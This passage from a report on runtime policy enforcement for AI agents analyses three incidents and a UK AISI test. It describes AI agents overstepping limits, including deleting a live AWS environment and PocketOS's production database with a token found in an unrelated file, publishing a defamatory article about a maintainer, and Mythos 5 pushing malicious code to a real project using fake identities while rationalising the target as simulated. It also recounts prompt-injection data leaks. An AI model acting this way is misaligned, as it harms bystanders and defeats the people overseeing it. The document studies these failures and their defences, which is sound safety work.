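- ***P*ᵢ**, the path so far, which means the *i* steps the agent has completed. Each step has a type, an input and an output. It may be a call to the language model, the use of a tool or a handover to another agent.
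- ***s*∗**, the action the agent proposes to take next. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- **Σ**, a record shared across all the organisation's agents, such as how sensitive the data in each running task has been.

The function returns the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. Kaptein and colleagues require it to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same probability. An auditor who has the saved inputs can therefore recalculate the probability behind every decision, even if the agent is unpredictable.

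The policy engine, a program outside the agent, calculates the scores and chooses one of three responses. "Pass" lets the action go ahead. "Steer" pauses the task while the engine gives the agent a hint about the rule, asks a person for approval or alerts somebody responsible. "Block" prevents the action, ends the task and reports the incident. The organisation sets the scores at which each response applies. *SARC* (2026), a related design, adds an approval queue that accounts for how long each action stays reversible.

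### The parts order, step by step

Suppose the boiler company labels its data from 0 to 4. The manufacturer's public catalogue is 0, customer records are 3 and bank details are 4. The company adopts an example policy from the paper:

score = *σ*ₘₐₓ / *σ*_ceiling if the action sends data outside the company, and 0 otherwise

Here *σ*ₘₐₓ is the highest label the agent has met during the task and *σ*_ceiling is the top of the scale, 4. The engine passes actions that score below 0.3, blocks those that score 0.9 or more, and asks a manager about the rest. One morning the agent works as follows:

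1. It reads the catalogue. The score is 0, the action passes, and *σ*ₘₐₓ stays at 0.
2. It emails the manufacturer to ask whether a valve is in stock. This sends data outside, but 0/4 is still 0, so the email goes.
3. It reads the records of three customers with broken boilers. Nothing leaves the company, so the action passes, and the engine raises *σ*ₘₐₓ to 3.
4. It proposes a second email to the manufacturer. The score is now 3/4, or 0.75, and the engine shows the draft to a manager.

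The two emails use the same tool and go to the same address, so a fixed permission would treat them alike. But the engine has recorded only that the agent read customer data before the second email, not that the email contains any. The draft may just ask for three valves.

If the manager approves, the engine adds the approval to the path. But this policy ignores approvals, so the email still scores 0.75 and the engine would pause it again. The company has to write a rule that lets an approved email through. Kaptein and colleagues give a separate example rule for high-risk agents. It returns 1 for an external action if the path contains no human approval and 0 if it does. As worded, any approval counts, so approving one harmless email would satisfy the rule for every later email in the task. A safer rule would tie the approval to the email's recipient and text.

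### Combining the scores

When several policies apply to an action, the engine combines their results:

*v*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₙ)

If the data policy returns 0.75 and a policy on task length returns 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.78. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. Two policies that each return 0.5 because of the same concern combine to 0.75, although the true probability may be only 0.5. Large sets of policies cause another problem, which the paper acknowledges. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, so the engine may stop an action that no single policy would have stopped.

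The score for a whole task, *v*ₜ, is the combined score at its last step. The organisation then chooses a risk budget *B* and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents within it:

maximise E[total *u*] while keeping E[total *v*ₜ] ≤ *B*

E is the expected value, *u* is the value of a task, and the totals cover all the organisation's agents. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. The formula has to include *u* because an engine that blocked everything would meet the budget but be useless.

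Scoring a task only by its last step is a weakness. If the manager approves the parts order and the agent then files an internal note, the data policy returns 0 for the note, so the task adds nothing to the total under that policy, even though an earlier email scored 0.75. Taking the highest score in the task would be better, though it would treat one risky email the same as twenty.

### Instructions, access control and runtime checks

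The company could instead tell the agent never to email customer data. This instruction makes a bad email less likely, but it can't block one that the agent tries to send. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a written warning against leaking data and then a document containing hidden instructions to leak it. The agent sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. When a separate program checked its actions, it sent none in five trials. The test was tiny and used a small, older model (GPT-4.1-mini). A newer model might resist more often, but the instruction would still not guarantee that it did.

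Access control is a simple kind of policy in the proposal. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not.

| Control | What it can express about the email | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Anything people can put into words, such as "no customer data in any form" | Nothing, since the agent may misread them or an attacker may override them |
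| Access control | Whether the agent may read records, and whether it may send external email | That the agent never uses a forbidden tool |
| Runtime check on the path | Whether the agent may send external email after reading records | That no email goes out against the rule, under two conditions |

Palumbo and colleagues state the two conditions, that every relevant action must pass through the check and that the facts supplied to the rules must be accurate. Kyvvu's agents call its engine before each step, so its guarantee holds only if the surrounding software prevents them from skipping the call. If the agent belongs to another company that supplies only logs, the engine can detect a violation afterwards but can't prevent it.

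Under these conditions, the rule still applies if the agent's behaviour drifts. However, Kaptein and colleagues warn that fixed rules may miss a gradual change in which each step stays below the threshold.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

The boiler company might split the work between a main agent that reads the records and a second agent that places orders. If the main agent shares its login, the ordering agent can read every customer's record too. Guda and colleagues had a similar problem with their identity-checking agents, which ran on service accounts with far more access than any one task needed. The access systems were designed for employees with job descriptions and had no process for limiting an account to one agent's function.

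*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that authority should become narrower each time one agent hands work to another. An ordinary permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. The main agent could instead issue a digital pass for one email to the manufacturer's orders address before five o'clock. One such pass, the macaroon, lets its holder add restrictions before handing it on but not remove any. Newer "invocation-bound" tokens also carry a signed record of who passed authority to whom, which would help an auditor trace an order back to a person.

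These newer tokens are early proposals. The service that receives a token has to be able to interpret its restrictions, and there is no shared vocabulary for describing a task such as "order the parts for this week's repairs".

A narrow pass also cannot replace a check on the path, because the ordering agent could put a door code in its one permitted email. A check on the path can fail when one agent hands work to another. If the main agent asks another agent to summarise customer records, its own path shows the handover but not the reading of customer data. Kaptein and colleagues say at least the sensitivity label should come back with the summary, but they leave open what else should come with it.

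Where the check runs also matters. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar invitation containing a hidden request to email the user's salary to an outsider. A check at the email service is hard to bypass, but it has only a valid pass and an outside address to go on, so it must either refuse all external email or let this one through. A check in the software that coordinates the agents can trace the request to the invitation, but an agent could bypass it by reaching the email service another way. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers.

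They found no mechanism in their sources that limits how much information an agent gathers relative to its task. The boiler company's data policy has this gap, because *σ*ₘₐₓ is 3 whether the agent reads three customer records or 5,000. An agent could also combine addresses with notes about when customers are away to work out which houses are empty, although no single record lists them.

### Who writes the rules and where the probabilities come from

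Kaptein and colleagues expect compliance staff to fill in templates, for example by choosing which actions need approval and at what level of sensitivity. They recommend that new rules only flag actions at first, so that staff can see what the rules would have stopped. Palumbo and colleagues write rules in Datalog, a logic language. One of their rules blocks any action that would complete Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A language model can translate a written policy into such rules, but it may drop or misstate a condition, so somebody has to compare the rules with the policy. The rules will also lack any condition that the company forgot to include in the policy.

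The probabilities are a bigger problem. The boiler company's 0.75 is a ratio of two labels, and nobody has found that three in four such emails break the rule. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's scores also indicate only how serious a concern is. Turning them into real probabilities would require many recorded tasks with every violation marked, and not enough of that data exists yet. Without it, a risk budget of 0.1 has no clear meaning. Yes-or-no rules are the better choice for now, and the paper expects most rules to be of that kind.

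Some of the probabilities can be estimated. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) propose testing each detector or redaction tool on files for which the right answer is known, then using the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. For a tool that failed on 3 of 300 files, that bound is about 2.6%.

They also show why multiplying such figures can mislead. In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the redaction has a 10% chance of failing, and the second file has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If these events are independent:

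chance from the first file = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

chance of a leak = 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But if the tool fails only on sensitive files, the first figure rises to 0.1. If the two sources of risk also never coincide, the chance of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. An engine that blocks at 30% would allow the action under the first calculation and stop it under the second.

Their method calculates a safe upper limit on the worst-case risk. This took an average of 0.22 seconds on one set of agent tasks and 0.30 seconds on another, which is quick enough for most office work. They generated the error rates for those tests at random and left out the more complex tasks. On long tasks the limit can rise to 100% even when each risk is small, and an engine that relied on it would then stop everything.

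### Paraphrases and new kinds of action

A filter that searches emails for names and addresses would miss "the widow at the end of the lane who keeps her key under a flowerpot". A check on the steps before the email can catch this because it does not depend on the wording. Palumbo and colleagues' system treats whatever the model writes as depending on everything in its context, so any email written after the model has read a customer's record counts as containing customer data, even a plain order for three valves.

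Paraphrased data can still escape through an agent's memory. The shared record in Kaptein and colleagues' proposal holds a sensitivity level for each active task. If the agent saves a note about a customer and reads it during a later task, the later task's level starts at 0 unless the note has kept its label.

A system needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. Palumbo and colleagues' system and *Tether* (2026) both let whoever writes the rules decide whether to allow or deny such actions. Denying them is safer but stops harmless new tools from working. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to 483 recorded attacks, and 136 of the attacks ended with an action that none of the rules covered, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter.

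Scripts are harder to handle. When an agent writes and runs a program, the engine may register only a single step, even though the program could read and email every customer record. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such programs in a closed environment that exposes each operation to the engine. They also assume that agents do not plan around the thresholds, an assumption they consider reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile.

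An attacker can falsify the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that trust a recipient who has already appeared in the user's contacts or accounts. They planted one line that looked like a contact entry, and the rules then missed 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs they would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the rules accepted only details returned by a lookup the agent had made. This change didn't reduce detection, but an attacker who controls the contact list could still get past the rules.

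### False alarms, delay and lost work

Kaptein and colleagues report no measurements of false alarms, delay or lost work. The nearest evidence comes from the related systems.

Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules, which required, for example, approval before an agent sent data outside, over recordings of agents at work. The rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of ordinary runs, and in banking tasks they did so in 79.2% of ordinary runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, and checking the earlier steps helped little. A narrower rule, which flagged email only to people outside the user's known contacts, reduced false alarms in office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%. The five rules raised an alarm before the harmful step in 52.4% of successful attacks, and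 only at that step in another 17.7%.

Palumbo and colleagues tested live agents on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. All three versions below repeated the user's request to the model as a basic defence.

| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Rules on whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
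| Stricter rules that block important actions after any untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The first set of rules reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. The second reduced it by more than half and added very little extra security. In separate customer service tests, the check itself typically took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, the average task took 7.7 seconds with the first set of rules and 5.9 seconds without them. Agents often try again after a block, which adds to the time.

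In the customer service tests, the rules increased the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The system tells the agent why it refused an action and lets it try another, whereas a block in Kaptein and colleagues' proposal ends the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks can raise success rates, by stopping an agent from corrupting data and making the task impossible to finish.

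*The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) reports less encouraging results from similar tests. Checks made conversations longer and more expensive without ensuring that agents finished safely, and some agents invented customer identities to get past a login step. Sah and Sah used two fairly small models, while Palumbo and colleagues used three of the leading models of the time, which may recover better from a refusal.

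The boiler company's strict rule would interrupt almost every order, because the agent has to read customer records to learn which parts to order. A tool that returned only part numbers and quantities, like the dental clinic's tool for appointment lengths, would avoid most of these interruptions. The engine would then pause only the few tasks that need both full records and outside email.

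## Three incidents: a cloud outage, a deleted database and a published attack on a programmer

The boiler company is invented, but real agents have deleted live systems and published text that nobody had reviewed. Three incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 left enough public evidence to examine what somebody wanted the agent to do, which permission let it do something else, and whether anyone had to approve the action. All three are still partly disputed.

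### Amazon's outage and its coding agent

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. Amazon sells it to customers, and its own engineers use it on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that part of AWS had failed for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to the news site GeekWire, the sources said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the service ran on. Nobody has published the instructions that the engineers gave Kiro.

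Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and Amazon says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it.

These accounts can be reconciled, because Amazon's statement explains why the deletion was possible and does not deny that Kiro chose it. Kiro could have made the same choice with a narrower role, and nothing would have broken. If Kiro had not been involved, somebody with the same broad role would still have had to delete a live environment. An engineer might do that by accident, but would be less likely to choose it as a repair. So the outage probably needed both the excess access and the agent's choice.

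Amazon is right that the role is the easier of the two to fix, because a company can correct a role and check that the correction works. But "user error" is an odd description when the same company made the agent, employed the user and ran the system, and resembles the blame-shifting that the AEPD warned about. Amazon also has a commercial interest in defending its product, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

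It is unclear from the public accounts whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting the environment, or whether the engineer agreed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon did not require a second person to review such changes at the time. It now requires peer review for access to production, the live system that customers use.

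One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Anyone who read the role's permissions could have seen that deletion was possible, though they could not have forecast that Kiro would choose it that day.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but never made it public. Amazon presumably knows which engineer was involved and what Kiro did, but outsiders can't check its conclusion. The number of outages is also disputed. The Financial Times reported a second one, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

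### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent ran in a tool called Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It then took these steps:

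1. It found that a login credential did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request.

The volume held the production database. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

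PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also let its holder delete volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and that its tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of Crane's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

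A narrower token might not have helped much. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. If PocketOS had needed to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete its database.

Railway carried out deletions requested by software immediately, without any check. Deletions made on its website took effect only after 48 hours and could be cancelled until then, evidently because Railway had foreseen that people would delete things by mistake. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, but Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set it to ask before running commands.

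When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every rule it had been given. This is poor evidence of the agent's reasons, although Crane treats it as a confession. A model can write a plausible apology whatever produced the command. Parts of the explanation can be checked. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirms that the wording is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions. But the rule covers commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had sent its request directly to Railway. Read literally, the rule did not forbid the deletion, and written instructions often leave gaps like this.

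The other records were good. Crane published the command, and Abdelwahab confirmed that Railway had received it with a valid token. Railway's system treated it like any other authenticated request, so Railway could tell from the token which customer's account was involved, but not whether a person or an agent had sent the command.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest, but it later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate backups at another site and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

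Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many readers blamed Crane instead. They have a point, since PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could read it. But Railway had designed a token whose powers its customer misunderstood, and it has since changed the deletion rule and how it handles backups.

### An article attacking a programmer

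Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the account was responding to a task labelled "good first issue". The account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

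Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the request. The account then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account had searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

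About a week later, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to create a website and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said nobody had ordered the article or read it before publication.

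The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The isolation didn't protect anyone else, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the program, but the project had no control over the agent's website.

Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind outside a laboratory, so the operator could hardly have predicted this particular article. A hostile post of some kind was easier to foresee. The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction not to stand down when it was right. An agent with those instructions and a blog, and with nobody reviewing its posts, was likely to offend somebody eventually.

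The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, which makes the incident a possible case of behavioural drift. The operator does not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed. The agent was combative by design if the operator wrote them, but if the agent added them itself, its behaviour may have changed unobserved. A dated history of this short file could have largely settled the question.

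The agent also may not have acted alone. Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. One person is unlikely to have done all that by hand, but the operator could have ordered the article in a single message that GitHub's records would not show. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that the available information could not rule out a human pretending to be an AI. The operator's story is unverified, so it doesn't remove this doubt. Shambaugh, who was the target of the article, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

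The agent's own comments don't help. One said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

The operator is responsible for having deployed the agent, but nobody has publicly identified them. They switched between models from several companies, so that no supplier could see everything the agent was doing. IMDA's advice to link each agent's identity to an accountable person would have helped, but an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to follow it.

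### Preventing, limiting and explaining the harm

| Incident | What would probably have prevented the harm | What would have limited it | What would only have explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's outage | A role that could not delete the live environment | A faster way to restore the service | A log of Kiro's actions and any approvals |
| PocketOS's database | A token that could only manage domains | A 48-hour delay on every deletion | The command and the agent's earlier messages |
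| The article on Shambaugh | A person reading each post before publication | Taking the article down the same day | The operator's messages and the history of SOUL.md |

Permissions work well in the first two cases because ordinary software can recognise a deletion, but it can't so easily recognise an unfair article. The agent would have made much the same tool call to publish a helpful note about a bug, and without a blog it could have posted its accusations in a GitHub comment. Someone has to read the text to prevent that, and the obvious reviewer was the operator, who had told the agent not to ask. Requiring approval protects other people only if the person giving it cares what happens to them.

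At PocketOS, a checkpoint would have helped, but less than a limited token. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should alarm any engineer, but it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that doesn't show whether it held test data or the live database. Requiring the sender to type "DELETE" would not have helped, because an agent can type it. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message.

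A delay protects equally against an agent, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen token, because it does not depend on anyone judging the request correctly. Somebody has to notice in time, but Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay would probably have spared the rental firms most of that Saturday's disruption. No similar safeguard exists for an article that people have already read.

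Good records helped Railway prevent a repeat. It could see exactly which request had caused the damage, and it closed that gap within days. Amazon added peer review. In December 2026 AWS also previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Separate identities could make it easier to give an agent less access than the engineer who uses it has. In Shambaugh's case, outsiders still don't know whether the remedy should be a better personality file, a ban on self-editing or a penalty for the operator.

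### What three incidents cannot show

The public learned of these incidents because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper and Crane and Shambaugh wrote about their own experiences. It would not have heard about a database that a company quietly restored or a deletion that a narrow permission blocked. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often agents cause harm or safeguards work.

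Similar reports have continued. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article, describes an agent that confused a live database with a test one in July, when backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In *Poll*, the programmer Sutter reports regularly hearing of agents deleting production data or causing outages. These reports don't establish how often agents fail in this way, because nobody has published how many tasks agents complete without such a failure, or knows what share of deletions reaches the press.

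Counting the failures is also difficult. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two outages and attributes the 13-hour one to a malfunction of Kiro, whereas Amazon says there was only one AWS outage and Kiro did not malfunction. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss, although Railway later recovered all the data. A researcher who added up such entries would be relying on these judgements.

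Companies' own classifications can change too. After outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that AI had not caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment.

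The incidents also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access. Amazon's claim that any tool or manual action could have caused its outage is plausible, but it doesn't address whether Kiro made an outage more likely. To test that, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and engineers with the same role delete live environments while doing similar work. It probably has much of the data for that comparison but has not published one.

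## The UK AI Security Institute incident: what tests can predict

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, could rerun an incident of its own to see whether the agent would do the same thing again, because it had a full record of what the agent had read, written and done. Outsiders could not do this for Amazon's outage or the deletion at PocketOS.

### What happened in July

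AISI tests how well new models can attack computer systems. It gives an agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and lets it work alone. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks.

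In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the most serious run, the agent decided that a public software project was a way into the simulated network. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted malicious code to them and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

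The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant. AISI's monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

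In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received these instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them. The error only partly explains the agents' behaviour, because they also acted against outsiders in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits without being told.

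### Running the incident again

The record showed Mythos 5 attacking a real person while describing that person as a simulated character. AISI tested whether this mistake caused the attack and published the results in October, in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

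A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the harness periodically has it write a summary of its work and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and restarted the task from there. They kept the challenge, the starting point and most of the summary the same, but varied the number of clarifications in the summary (lines indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test) from none to 16 in steps of two. The replays had no internet access, and another model simulated the responses to the agent's tool calls.

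The researchers replayed each of the nine versions 25 times on each of ten models. Adding clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though the summary now stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. When they added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

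Missing information was therefore not the main cause, at least at this stage of the task. A direct order worked much better than the facts, but three in 25 is a poor result for an order, and with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The edited summary still contained the agent's own list of next steps, some of them aimed at the maintainer. Mythos 5 may have been following that plan rather than the corrections, which is not quite the same as ignoring facts about harm in general.

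Anthropic's own replays suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's reasoning there to mention a possible danger to real people. But in replays from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, or 5% if the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic hypothesises that an attack gathers a kind of "momentum".

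AISI's replays began after the agent had approached the project, so its results fit the later part of this pattern. AISI also gave the model more information, while Anthropic inserted the worry about harm directly into the model's reasoning. Anthropic's result shows that this worry can prevent an attack if it comes early, but it doesn't show how to make the model produce it without intervention. If the momentum hypothesis is right, an approval checkpoint before an agent first contacts an outsider would help more than a later one.

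### What the model did and what it answered

Järviniemi and colleagues also started copies of the model from the same summaries and asked them questions instead of letting them continue working. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked when left to work from the same summaries. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

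The size of this gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for its answers. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and observed none that the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the correct year.

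As an attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, though its tool calls gave it little reason to. A model that reviewed 25 of these replays found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18, and evidence for a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they could not confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained it.

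An approver therefore cannot find out what an agent will do by asking it. This complicates the FDA's idea of a competence assessment, which would begin by testing a device's knowledge. A model could pass that stage and still act differently in the middle of a long task. The assessment would have to rely mostly on the later stages, with real or simulated patients.

### What replay adds to a log

A log records what an agent did on one occasion. The log of this incident contained both the false statement about the maintainer and the attack, but it could not show whether one had caused the other. The researchers could find out by changing the information in replays and observing whether the behaviour changed too.

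A single replay would have shown very little, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose an investigator replays the early part of the attack once as it was and once with the edited reasoning, and that Anthropic's rates of 83% and 13% are correct. Then:

chance of an attack only in the original version = 0.83 × 0.87 ≈ 72%

chance of the same outcome in both = (0.83 × 0.13) + (0.17 × 0.87) ≈ 26%

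In the remaining 2% of cases, the model would attack only in the edited version. The investigator would therefore miss even an effect this large, or get it backwards, more than a quarter of the time. If the edit made no difference and the model attacked half the time in both versions, a single pair of replays would still, a quarter of the time, seem to show that the edit worked. To detect a small effect, such as the difference between 2% and 5%, an investigator would need hundreds of replays of each version.

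Replays also don't show how likely the whole incident was. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications, but it acted against outsiders in only nine of its 43 original runs. By the time a replay starts, the agent has already made most of the decisions that led to the attack.

Few organisations could repeat this work. AISI had the agent's full context, the same model and the model's complete written reasoning, which suppliers often show customers only in summary. The furniture shop in Dublin would have only a record of its agent's tool calls, and its supplier might no longer offer the model version the agent had used.

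### Clean results and their causes

Järviniemi and colleagues also built a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each scenario, an agent has a security challenge to solve and could attack an outsider to the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

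| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
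| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both recorded zero attacks, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would not work, so it might well attack an easier target, and a more capable successor might succeed against the same one. An approver who saw only the attack counts would treat the two models alike.

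Whether a model starts a task or takes it over also affects its behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in these scenarios, but both often continued the attack in the replays, where they took over a task that Mythos 5 had begun. Something similar could happen in ordinary use if a supplier replaces the model behind an agent partway through a job. A company that tested the new model only on fresh tasks would not find out how it handles a bad plan that another model started.

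### When a model suspects a test

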